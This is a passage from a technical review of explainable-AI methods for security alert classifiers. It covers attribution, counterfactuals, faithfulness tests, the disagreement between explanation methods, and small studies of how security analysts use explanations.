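Mohseni and colleagues also tested the effect of redundant features by adding exact copies of 20 features. In one type of tree model, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit, although the detector was as accurate as before. In a second type, the losses were less regular. The new trees can use either the original or its copy, so the divided credit may be a fair account of the model. But it can mislead an analyst who is trying to avoid counting evidence twice. If the laptop classifier had one column for the domain's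 age and another for its registration date, each might receive 20% of the credit instead of 40%, and the analyst might not discount her own lookup of the domain enough.

Exact computation requires the score for every set of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets. Practical versions therefore take samples or use the model's structure. They also need a definition of an unknown feature, since every program has a file size. Lundberg and Lee averaged the score over the values that the unknown features might take, given the known ones. A common shortcut treats the features as independent and takes the unknown values from other files, which can produce programs that could not exist.

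An analyst typically sees the result as a waterfall plot, in which bars push the score up or down from a starting value. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) shows one for a ransomware sample. The longest bar is for a score that measures constants typical of encryption code, and the range of imported functions and patterns of machine instructions add support. This helps an analyst who expects ransomware to encrypt files, but a harmless backup program may also contain encryption code, so she still has to find out who installed the program and what it did to the user's files.

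The units of feature attributions are another obstacle. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends telling an administrator that a camera sent an unusual number of connection requests to many destinations, instead of reporting a high feature weight. Language models can do some of this translation, but rewording a contribution of 0.45 doesn't turn it into a likelihood ratio, which weight-of-evidence explanations are meant to provide. Attribution methods can also disagree about the same alert.

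### Highlighted images, text and code

When the input is an image, a web page or a program, a saliency map can colour the parts that mattered. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the score would change if one input value changed slightly. Gradients can miss important features. If a model gives the same score for 50 and 51 failed logins, the gradient for that count is zero, even if the failed logins triggered the alert. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral starting point, such as no failed logins, to the actual value.

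Occlusion is a more direct method that replaces one part of the input with a neutral value and records how far the score falls. For the packed program, removing the packing lowers the score by 0.7 and removing the memory writes lowers it by 0.6. These falls add up to 1.3, more than the total rise of 0.8, which shows that the features work together. But shaded regions on a screen don't usually show these sums.

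Security researchers have applied highlighting to many kinds of evidence. Nadeem and colleagues describe systems that mark vulnerable lines of source code for software developers, and others that mark the web address characters, text or logo that made a page look like phishing. In malware analysis, *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2025) highlights regions of the control flow graph, a map of the order in which blocks of a program can run. In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) work at the level of assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. Their graphs can be very large, so they merge parts of each graph and let the user control the size of the final explanation.

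Highlighting gives an analyst a place to start reading. A highlighted block of code might contain a routine she recognises from an earlier attack, which would itself be evidence. But highlighting shows only which code influenced the model's score, and she has to work out what is suspicious about it. If she cannot, she has learned little beyond the score.

### Rules and surrogate trees

A rule gives conditions under which the model returns a certain verdict. For the packed program, it would be "if the program is packed and writes to other programs' memory, then malware". This rule includes the fact that was missing from the Shapley values. The analyst can also check each condition, and if she finds that one is false, she knows the rule doesn't support the alert.

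Some methods produce a rule for one case. Others build a surrogate, such as a small decision tree trained to imitate the black box's classifications. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is an if-then rule. Nadeem and colleagues describe a project that extracted rules from a trained neural network and put them into an expert system, which security analysts could use to classify new incidents.

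Guidotti and colleagues distinguish a surrogate's accuracy (how well it agrees with the truth) from its fidelity (how well it agrees with the black box). High overall fidelity can be almost meaningless when alerts are rare. The laptop classifier raised 1,094 alerts on 100,000 events, so a surrogate that never raised an alert would still agree with it 98.9% of the time. An analyst would need to know how often the surrogate agrees with the classifier on the alerts themselves.

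Rules also lose their advantage as their number grows. Nadeem and colleagues report that security analysts generally found it helpful when one dashboard showed an approximation of the path behind an alert. Another system let malware analysts explore a random forest path by path, but Nadeem and colleagues objected that looking through about 100 trees at once does not make the model easier to decipher.

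### Similar past cases

An explanation by example shows the analyst earlier cases that resemble the current one and, if the organisation keeps good records, how each one ended. The system usually finds these cases by measuring distances between the cases' features or between the model's internal representations of them.

These outcomes can help her judge whether the alert is a real attack, as well as understand the model. If 3 of the 20 most similar past alerts were real attacks, the probability that this one is real is roughly 15%, compared with 8.7% for alerts in general. With only 20 cases the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The case files may be more useful than the percentage. If 12 of the false alarms came from the same invoicing macro, she can ask the IT department about that macro.

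However, she should not treat the past outcomes as independent evidence, because the score already partly reflects them if the classifier learned from the same cases. Similarity is also difficult to judge, because two programs with nearly the same measurements can do different things. A program that uses a new method of attack may have no close neighbours.

Nadeem and colleagues' review describes a method that compares the prediction for an input with those for its nearest neighbours and treats disagreement as a reason to distrust the prediction. Another method groups alerts into clusters, so that analysts only have to examine outliers and a sample from each new cluster. Because analysts review examples instead of every alert, the second method may help someone with 1,094 alerts more than an extra panel beside each alert would.

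### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have led to a different verdict, such as "the score would fall below the threshold if the domain were more than 90 days old". Methods of this kind search for the smallest such change:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to score(x′) < threshold

where x is the actual case and x′ the altered one. Some methods build x′ from scratch, and others look for the most similar real case on the other side of the threshold. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) begins with Shapley values to identify the factors that speak for or against a class.

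The packed program has two minimal counterfactuals. Without packing, its score would be 0.2, and without the memory writes, it would be 0.3. Both scores are below the 0.5 threshold, so the analyst learns that the alert depends on both features. If her tool shows only one counterfactual, which is common because people want short explanations, she learns that one feature is necessary but not that the other is too.

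*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes counterfactuals as particularly suitable for security teams because analysts can use them to decide what to investigate. For example, if an alert would disappear were the domain older, the analyst should check that the lookup service returned the right date. If the date is right, the alert stands. Developers can use the same idea to repair software. One system in Nadeem and colleagues' review finds the most similar piece of code that is not vulnerable and uses it as a patch.

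A counterfactual describes the model's behaviour, not the causes of an attack. An attacker who waits 90 days before using a domain gets a lower score but is no less dangerous. Anyone who can see many counterfactuals can use them as instructions for avoiding detection, so a company has good reason to restrict access to them. The suggested change may also be impossible, unless the method excludes values that no real program could have.

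### Confidence and uncertainty

Some interfaces show the model's confidence as well as how it reached its score. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) treats a confidence display as a style of explanation, alongside written reasons and counterfactuals. Even a calibrated score describes the model's average performance on cases like those used to check it, so an analyst also needs to know whether the current case resembles them.

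In *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, Smith, Acquesta and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories (2021) proposed measuring how close a case lies to training examples of the predicted class, whether it falls outside the region the training data cover, and how near it is to the boundary between classes. They tried these measures on malicious PDF files, including some altered with attackers' techniques to avoid detection. The altered files lay in sparsely populated regions of the data.

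This information affects how much weight the analyst should give the alert in the odds form. The alert's likelihood ratio of 95 came from the classifier's detection and false alarm rates on ordinary events. Nobody has measured the ratio for events unlike anything in the training data, and it could be much closer to 1, so for those events the analyst should rely more on her own evidence. This kind of warning doesn't identify the unusual feature, so it works best alongside another form of explanation.

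Developers do not always show analysts how uncertain an explanation is. *PROVEX* (2025), an explanation system for intrusion detectors that analyse which processes accessed which files, calculates the uncertainty of each connection it highlights, but the published version left these figures out of the analyst's report.

### Models that people can read

The usual alternatives to an explained black box are linear models, small decision trees and short lists of rules. Drebin, which Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014, is an early security example that uses a linear model to detect malicious Android apps. It extracts features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Each feature has a weight, and the app's score is the sum of the weights of its features. Drebin can therefore list the features that contributed most to the score and exactly how much each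 one contributed.

Such a model cannot represent the packed program's scores, because packing and memory writes each have a single weight, whether or not the other is present. A developer who knows about the combination can add "packed and writes to other programs' memory" as a third feature with a weight of 0.5. The model then reproduces all four scores, and the analyst can read the reason directly from it. Readable models often depend on experts adding features like this.

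The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a post hoc explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, because an explanation that was always right would be the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its user cannot tell when. Rudin also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She added that it is hard to combine a black box's output with outside information when the user cannot tell what the output already takes into account.

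The main reply is that some data have no meaningful features. A single byte of a program or pixel of an image means very little, so a formula with a weight for each would be useless even if every weight were visible. Bhusal and colleagues add that complex models often outperform simple ones on raw data such as system logs. A decision tree with thousands of branches is also unreadable in practice, and Nadeem and colleagues found a study that had turned a readable model into a black box by replacing the feature names with numbers.

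*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a model designed to be accurate and to explain its own verdicts. XSEC learns small groups of features and compares each group with prototypes, which are learned patterns typical of a class. It calculates the verdict from the similarities and lists the features in the best-matching groups as the explanation. A neural network processes each group before the comparison, so a person cannot follow the whole calculation. The listed features also have only positive weights, so the analyst can't see evidence against the verdict.

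XSEC was less accurate than an ordinary neural network on four of five tasks and equally accurate on the fifth. For malicious PDF files, XSEC had an accuracy of 98.95% and a false alarm rate of 0.70%, compared with 99.85% and 0.10% for the ordinary network. In a queue where 1 file in 1,000 was malicious, about 12% of XSEC's alerts would be right, compared with 50% of the ordinary network's. However, the difference in false alarms probably amounted to a dozen test files or fewer, and a version of XSEC with twice as many prototypes per class produced no false alarms, though its explanations for that task were slightly less faithful.

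The explanations did reveal a limitation of the data. On one network dataset, XSEC relied heavily on a packet's minimum time to live, a counter that each router lowers. Most harmless traffic had a value of 31, and attacks often had higher values. Shreekumar and colleagues noted that this pattern was specific to the dataset. The counter depends on the network's layout and the computers' settings, so an analyst who saw it at the top of an alert would have good reason to give the alert less weight.

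### Methods built for security

General methods such as LIME assume that features act independently, which is a poor fit for code, where neighbouring bytes form one instruction. LEMNA, a 2018 method for security classifiers, replaces LIME's single linear formula with a mixture of several, so it can follow a curved boundary between classes. It also adds a penalty called the fused lasso, which discourages large differences between the coefficients of adjacent features. Neighbouring bytes therefore tend to receive similar weights and appear to the analyst as a block.

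LEMNA's design fits the problem well, but Bhusal and colleagues report that in later tests it may not have performed as well as LIME and SHAP on security tasks. It is also slow, taking 2,297 seconds to explain the test set of PDF files in Shreekumar and colleagues' comparison, while SHAP took 402 and LIME 194. LEMNA's time of about a second per file is acceptable when an analyst opens one alert, but too slow for a company that wants to explain every event.

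More recent work often builds explanations into the detection process. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a system for finding malware in computer memory, checks whether the explanation of a verdict is stable. It routes cases with unstable explanations differently from cases with confident verdicts and stable explanations. The explanation affects which cases reach an analyst, so it can help her even if she doesn't read it. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) deals with detectors that divide programs among specialised sub-models.

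Much less work has gone into finding out who would use these methods. Of the 75 studies Nadeem and colleagues reviewed, 17 did not specify the intended user, and another six treated the model's designer and its user as the same person. Only 22.3% of the reviewed work supported designers, who need to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. The user studies that researchers did carry out had a median of eight participants. The papers on two of the newer systems, *PROVEX* and the 2025 system for highlighting control flow graphs, left tests with analysts to future work. Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, judged that widespread practical use was still a long way off.

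### Which form answers which question

The table uses the packed program throughout. The figures for past cases and training data are invented for illustration.

| Form | Question | Example | What the analyst still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Why this score? | Packing 0.45, memory writes 0.35 | That only the combination is alarming |
| Highlighting | Where is the suspicious part? | The block of code that writes to another program's memory | What is wrong with that part |
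| Rule or surrogate tree | Under what conditions does the model raise an alert? | Packed and writes to other programs' memory | How often the rule is right about real malware |
| Counterfactual | Why not another class? | Without packing, the score would be 0.2 | Whether the program is harmless |
| Similar past cases | What resembles it? | 3 of the 20 most similar programs were malware | Whether the similarity is relevant |
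| Confidence or uncertainty | How sure is the model? | Few training programs resemble this one | Which feature is unusual |
| Readable model | How does the model reach any score? | All four scores and the weights behind them | Whether a black box would have been more accurate |

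## Do explanations describe the model correctly?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what drove the model's output. An analyst usually can't judge this from the explanation alone, because a sensible explanation may still be wrong about the model. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, give an example from VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. The network had flagged a snippet that copies 100 characters into a space meant for 50. LIME highlighted the copying command, which is where the flaw is. Integrated gradients highlighted an earlier command that fills the source text with characters, which LIME marked as evidence against a flaw. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation, but it would be wrong about the model if the network was really responding to the earlier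 command.

### Deleting the top features

A common test of faithfulness deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. If those features drove the score, it should fall quickly. Warnecke and colleagues defined

DAₖ = the score for the original class after setting the k highest-ranked features to zero

and took the area under the curve as k increases. This is roughly the average score that remains during the deletions, so a smaller area is better. For the packed program, an explanation that ranks packing first does better, because deleting packing lowers the score further than deleting the memory writes does.

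They compared six methods on four neural networks: VulDeePecker, a detector of malicious PDF files, and two detectors of malicious Android apps, one of which reads raw code. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. The table shows averages over the four networks. Its last column comes from a later comparison by Bhusal and colleagues, who measured how the features' attributions correlate with the drops in the model's predicted probability when those features change.

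| Method | Score left during deletion (lower is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Correlation with drops (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | – |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.217 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | – |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| Occlusion | – | – | 0.676 |

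Integrated gradients and LRP use the network's internal weights, whereas LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only query it from outside. The two groups' results differed most on raw Android code. Deleting the features that SHAP or LEMNA ranked highest hardly changed the score (areas under the curve of 0.97 and 0.98), while deleting those that integrated gradients ranked highest gave an area of 0.50. On VulDeePecker, LIME and integrated gradients had almost the same average area (0.571 and 0.574), so the averages don't show which was right about the flawed snippet.

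A company that buys a classifier often cannot see its weights. Warnecke and colleagues suggested training a copy on the classifier's outputs and explaining the copy instead. The top ten features for the copy and the original overlapped by about 70% for one Android detector and 55% for the PDF detector.

The deletion test uses only the order of the features, so for the packed program, attributions of 0.45 and 0.35 do as well as 0.79 and 0.01. The result also depends on what counts as deletion. Setting a yes-or-no feature to zero makes it absent, but setting a domain's age to zero makes the domain look brand new, which could raise the laptop classifier's score. The test can also miss redundant features. If the classifier raises an alert when either the domain's age or its registration date looks suspicious, deleting one changes nothing, although the model uses both.

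Bhusal and colleagues' correlation, which accounts for the sizes of the attributions, produced a different ranking of methods. Plain gradients came last. Occlusion did well, although its explanations looked poor. For malicious PDF files, it ranked the time zone of the creation date first and left out the counts of JavaScript elements, a well-known warning sign. They concluded that numerical measures alone can mislead. Occlusion may have scored well partly because its own calculation is almost the same as the test.

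But the odd list may also have been accurate. Warnecke and colleagues trained their PDF detector on the same dataset, and integrated gradients also ranked the time zone highly there. The time zone appeared in 99.9% of the malicious files and 85.5% of the harmless ones. If a model has learned a quirk of its training data, a faithful explanation will look strange to an expert.

### Randomising the model

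Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on the model. In the first test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be describing what it learned. In the second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but could only guess on new images. A map that looks the same for such a network and a properly trained one gives no information about how images relate to their labels.

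Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without access to the model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. For a picture of a bird, the pattern of positive and negative values soon lost all correlation with the original map, but the outline remained visible after several layers were randomised because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

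Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's output depends on the model's weights, which can also be true of a wrong explanation. Failing the test doesn't prove that a method is wrong either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed this modified test, so its failure in the original test depended partly on the images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the check. It reports low similarity after randomisation and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which is a stronger conclusion than the test can support.

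### Repeating the explanation

Because LIME, SHAP and LEMNA rely on random samples, they can explain the same alert differently each time. Warnecke and colleagues ran every method three times on the same cases and counted how many top features the runs shared. For the PDF detector, two SHAP lists of ten had about four features in common. That is more than chance, since two random lists drawn from the detector's 135 features would share fewer than one on average, but an analyst who reopened an alert would still see about six new features out of ten. For raw Android code, where an app can have about half a million features, two SHAP lists of 50 shared fewer than one on average.

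Sampling can also fail completely. SHAP returned zeros for every feature of one harmless Android app, because removing features at random almost never makes a harmless app look malicious, which leaves the method with nothing to compare. Warnecke and colleagues estimated that sampling-based methods could not properly explain more than 65% of the apps in that dataset. An analyst asking why the model cleared an app may therefore get no explanation.

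Running a method repeatedly can detect noise but not consistent mistakes. Gradient methods have no random step, so they score a perfect 1.0 whether or not their explanations are correct. A method that listed the same ten features for every file would also score 1.0. Bhusal and colleagues also measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and counted less change as better. This is reasonable if the model's output changes smoothly. But if the model's score drops sharply once a domain is 30 days old, a faithful explanation should also change sharply there.

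### Why methods disagree

More sampling reduces the noise but does not make different methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and the methods still ranked features differently. They also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

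From the interviews they derived six measures of agreement. The simplest compares the k top features of two explanations, a and b:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same position, the same sign (raising or lowering the score), or both. The last two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

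Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models of criminal defendants' risk, credit risk, news topics and photographs. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. Feature agreement, the overlap between two methods' top features, looked better on those data, but the models had only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. For photographs, agreement also depended on the size of the image pieces being scored. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, whereas the correlation was 0.001 for two gradient methods that scored single pixels.

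Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the score for each failed login and 0.01 for each file opened, and a laptop has 2 failed logins and 50 opened files. The gradient is 0.10 for logins and 0.01 for files, so logins rank first. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, attribute 0.20 to the logins and 0.50 to the files, so files rank first. Both results are exactly right, because one more failed login would raise the score by more than one more opened file would, but the opened files account for more of the present score. Krishna and colleagues also found that plain gradients consistently disagreed with integrated gradients, while each agreed with a method that makes a similar calculation.

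This also explains some of the conflict between the faithfulness tests. A gradient describes how the model's output responds to tiny changes in a feature, but deleting the feature is a large change, so a gradient can score badly on a deletion test and still describe the effect of tiny changes correctly.

An analyst who sees two conflicting lists should therefore find out what each one measures, but practitioners rarely seem to do this. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had met such conflicts at work how they resolved them. Seven had a personal rule, such as preferring a favourite method or the more recent paper, five had no clear method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. When participants chose between conflicting explanations in the survey, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one matched their intuition better. This is risky for last-mile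 synthesis because an analyst who keeps only the explanation she expected will learn little about the model from it.

Another response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). The analyst then less often has to choose between conflicting lists, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

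Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be used to answer certain questions, however well they are computed. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which includes both of these. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and an average score over some comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

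A model with a single feature, the domain's age, shows the difficulty. Completeness fixes the attribution as

attribution = score for this case − average score

If a three-day-old domain scores 0.9 and the average score is 0.1, the attribution is 0.8. One model might lower the score steadily as the domain ages, another might give 0.9 to every domain under 30 days old, and a third might peak at ten days. All three produce the same attribution if they score this domain 0.9 and average 0.1, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether a domain a few days older would score lower, higher or the same.

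The general theorem treats this as a test between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the case. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it isn't. For any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

in the worst case, and a coin flip already achieves 1. The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the model could take a wide range of shapes, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

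Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

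Some explanations are still correct despite the theorem. SHAP correctly divides the gap between the classifier's score and the average score among the features. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for very small changes to the input. A user with a definite question can also change the input and run the classifier again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Trying 20 values for each of 135 features requires 2,700 runs, which take little compute for most classifiers. Trying every combination of those values for all 9,045 pairs of features would require about 3.6 million runs.

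Another option is to attribute predictions to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also gives a positive result for group attributions. For the packed program, a group attribution would assign the 0.5 to the combination of packing and memory writes instead of splitting it between the two.

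Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with about fifty authors. They argue, much as Rudin does, that any post hoc explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify the model's predictions against real outcomes. The argument works against surrogates presented as reproducing the whole model, but an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "Without packing, the score would be 0.2" is exactly true of the malware classifier, and anyone who can run the classifier can check it.

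### Explanations under attack

In security, the person who made the file or sent the traffic may want the explanation to be wrong. Warnecke and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that make small changes to an input. The first causes the classifier to make a mistake while the explanation still looks normal. The second keeps the verdict the same but makes the explanation show whatever the attacker chose. An analyst might then dismiss a correct alert because the listed reasons looked harmless. A dishonest supplier can also build a model that detects the artificial variants LIME and SHAP use and processes them differently from real cases.

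Warnecke and colleagues judged none of the six methods robust to attack, but they relied on earlier research and ran no attacks themselves. Most of that research used images, where tiny changes to pixels go unnoticed. Similar changes to a program would often break it, and the attacks also require access to the model or control over how it answers queries. The researchers therefore considered the practical danger hard to judge.

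Bhusal and colleagues review several defences. Developers can train the model on manipulated examples, which also tends to make its explanations more stable, or use explanation methods with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. They can also check alerts against knowledge from outside the model. In Bhusal and colleagues' own experiments, unusually spread-out or concentrated attributions helped identify manipulated images, with up to 99.6% precision and 93.5% recall on one set of small photographs. But the statistic and threshold had to change with the dataset, and attributions from integrated gradients did not show a usable difference between manipulated and unmanipulated images. One expert they interviewed pointed out that an attacker who knew about the check could adapt to it.

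### Using an explanation that may be wrong

An unfaithful explanation can still lead an analyst to real evidence. SHAP had one of the lowest faithfulness scores in Bhusal and colleagues' comparison, yet one of the features it listed for malicious PDF files interested a malware expert with over ten years' experience. The feature came from the author field, and the expert had never considered it a sign of malware. It might not be one, but an analyst can check it in the file, so a wrong explanation wastes only some time.

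Conversely, a faithful explanation may not help an analyst decide. For the PDF detector, integrated gradients ranked JavaScript highly, and JavaScript is real evidence because 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones contained it, a likelihood ratio of about 15. The method also gave a high rank to a feature for the average position of pages, but practically every file of both kinds had that feature, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. On VulDeePecker, the explanations highlighted many semicolons and brackets, which Warnecke and colleagues took as a sign that the network had learned peculiarities of its training data. That is valuable to the developer, but an analyst with one flagged snippet learns only to give the alert less weight.

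Faithfulness matters most when the analyst uses the explanation to avoid counting evidence twice. If the model already took full account of the domain's age but the explanation leaves it out, she will treat her own lookup of the domain as new evidence and overestimate the probability of an attack. If the explanation wrongly includes it, she will discount her lookup and underestimate the probability. Investigating the laptop won't expose either error, because both are about the model. She could test the explanation by increasing the domain's age in the input and rerunning the classifier to see whether the score changes, provided she also changes the registration date and any other input that carries the same information.

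## What do security and intelligence analysts ask of an explanation?

Practitioners want explanations both to check the model and to understand the event it has flagged. Researchers have worked mainly on methods for checking the model, which in some teams is not the analyst's job. The evidence on what practitioners want comes from interviews, one deployment in a live security team and early feedback on a prototype. These studies are small, and they show much more about what practitioners ask for than about what makes their decisions more accurate.

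### Checking the model or understanding the event

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Only two were security analysts. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester. The interviewers described four forms of explanation, adapted to each person's work, and asked whether these explanations would help.

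| Form of explanation | Thought it would help (of 18) | Had met something like it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Features that mattered most | 15 | 3 |
| Model's confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar past cases | 16 | 3 |
| Relevant history of the same file or address | 16 | 4 |

The approval carries less weight because most participants had never used what they were judging. Two of them thought none of the four forms would meet their need.

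Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right. A developer could see whether it had learned the intended features, and an analyst could decide whether an alert deserved follow-up. Nine wanted to understand the event itself. One manager expected to learn from the model, because a characteristic it picked out would shape what he looked for afterwards. Nobody said the confidence figure helped them understand an event, since a percentage doesn't describe what happened.

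Another manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's check engine light, which tells the driver that something is wrong but leaves her to spend time finding out what. He wanted to know who was attacking, why, and which network addresses and ports to block. Others asked for similar past cases, but only relevant ones. A developer had found that the closest matches from everywhere confused people, and that matches from their own environment were more practical. The manager who made the check engine comparison wanted cases from the last 90 to 120 days, because attackers in a current campaign probably behave alike.

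A security engineer suggested showing how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. This might save time, but if those colleagues had all seen the same score, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Suggesting actions is also risky, because a wrong action could make the system worse. One manager doubted that suggestions were needed, because his team already had playbooks, which are approved lists of steps for each kind of event.

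The participants also disagreed about confidence figures. One manager proposed investigating by hand whenever the model's confidence was below 70%, whereas a researcher said that a figure of 72% makes security people nervous because they want to be either right or wrong. Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham and his team used a computational model of decision making to propose a much higher threshold, accepting a system's recommendation only above 94% confidence when there is no other evidence (*Why AI systems need to explain themselves*, from the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, CREST).

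As with the laptop alerts, the right threshold for each team depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the confidence figure is calibrated, a threshold of 94% makes sense when wrongly accepting a recommendation is about 16 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one.

Participants were more concerned with accuracy than with explanations. Most regarded a tool's ability to classify correctly as a key factor in its adoption, and their main complaint was false alarms. Halving the laptop classifier's false alarm rate would remove about 500 of its 1,094 alerts, which might well save more work than explaining all of them. Participants also did not always find hand-written rules easier to follow than a model. Rules become hard to interpret when they are complex or somebody else wrote them, and one manager described staff hunting for a rule's author to ask what an alert meant.

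Some participants worried that explanations would create more work. In one manager's experience, every tool's alerts needed investigating, so an explanation would add to that work. A security engineer pointed out that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Mink and colleagues recommended judging explanations by whether they save users time over the whole task, but didn't measure this. They also did not claim that their 18 interviews represented the profession.

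### An explanation tool that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, Sandia National Laboratories, US, 2022) describes what happened when researchers added an explanation tool to a working security team's systems. Eleven analysts took turns handling incidents. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the new tool used Tree SHAP to list the ten features that most influenced each label. Red bars pointed towards malicious and green bars towards benign.

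The researchers recorded clicks and other actions in the background for 36 days before the new tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. Over both periods, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for deeper investigation. Analysts opened an older explanation display for 2 of the 9 events before the new tool arrived, and opened the new tool for 2 of the 8 events afterwards. The researchers also sent the analysts a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, and one completed it.

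The tool's location was partly to blame, because analysts saw the classifier's label on their main dashboard but had to open a separate program and expand a menu to see the explanation. Some analysts also missed the researchers' day of training and later gave that as their reason for not using the tool. Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that they had also been wrong to assume that understanding the model's reasoning would help analysts sort alerts. The classifier was one of several detectors, which often contradicted each other, and the analysts could look at the suspicious file itself or at displays that earlier colleagues had helped to design. Following the same manual steps for every alert may also have kept their judgements consistent.

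This deployment is good evidence that analysts may ignore an explanation, but it provides almost no evidence about accuracy. The paper's abstract reports that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, and *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) makes the same claim about a deployed explanation tool. But the results show only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. They agreed in 15 of the 16 events for which it gave a definite label, and the other was still open. The analysis also excludes the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, so it would miss any explanation that helped someone dismiss a false alarm. The average time to close an event with an opened explanation rose from 85 minutes to 724, but each average comes from two events, and one of those events stayed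 open for almost a day.

The researchers then looked for people who did need to question the model. They interviewed three colleagues who maintained it or supported its maintenance, which involved finding its mistakes, choosing new training examples and retraining it. All three said that the tool lacked the most important information, the model's confidence. Interviewees also asked for definitions of the features, since a name like "pdf text keyword view" means little to anyone who did not build the model, and for the evidence behind each feature. Analysts who saw that a PDF had a suspicious feature wanted to see the part that triggered it, but had to open another program to find it.

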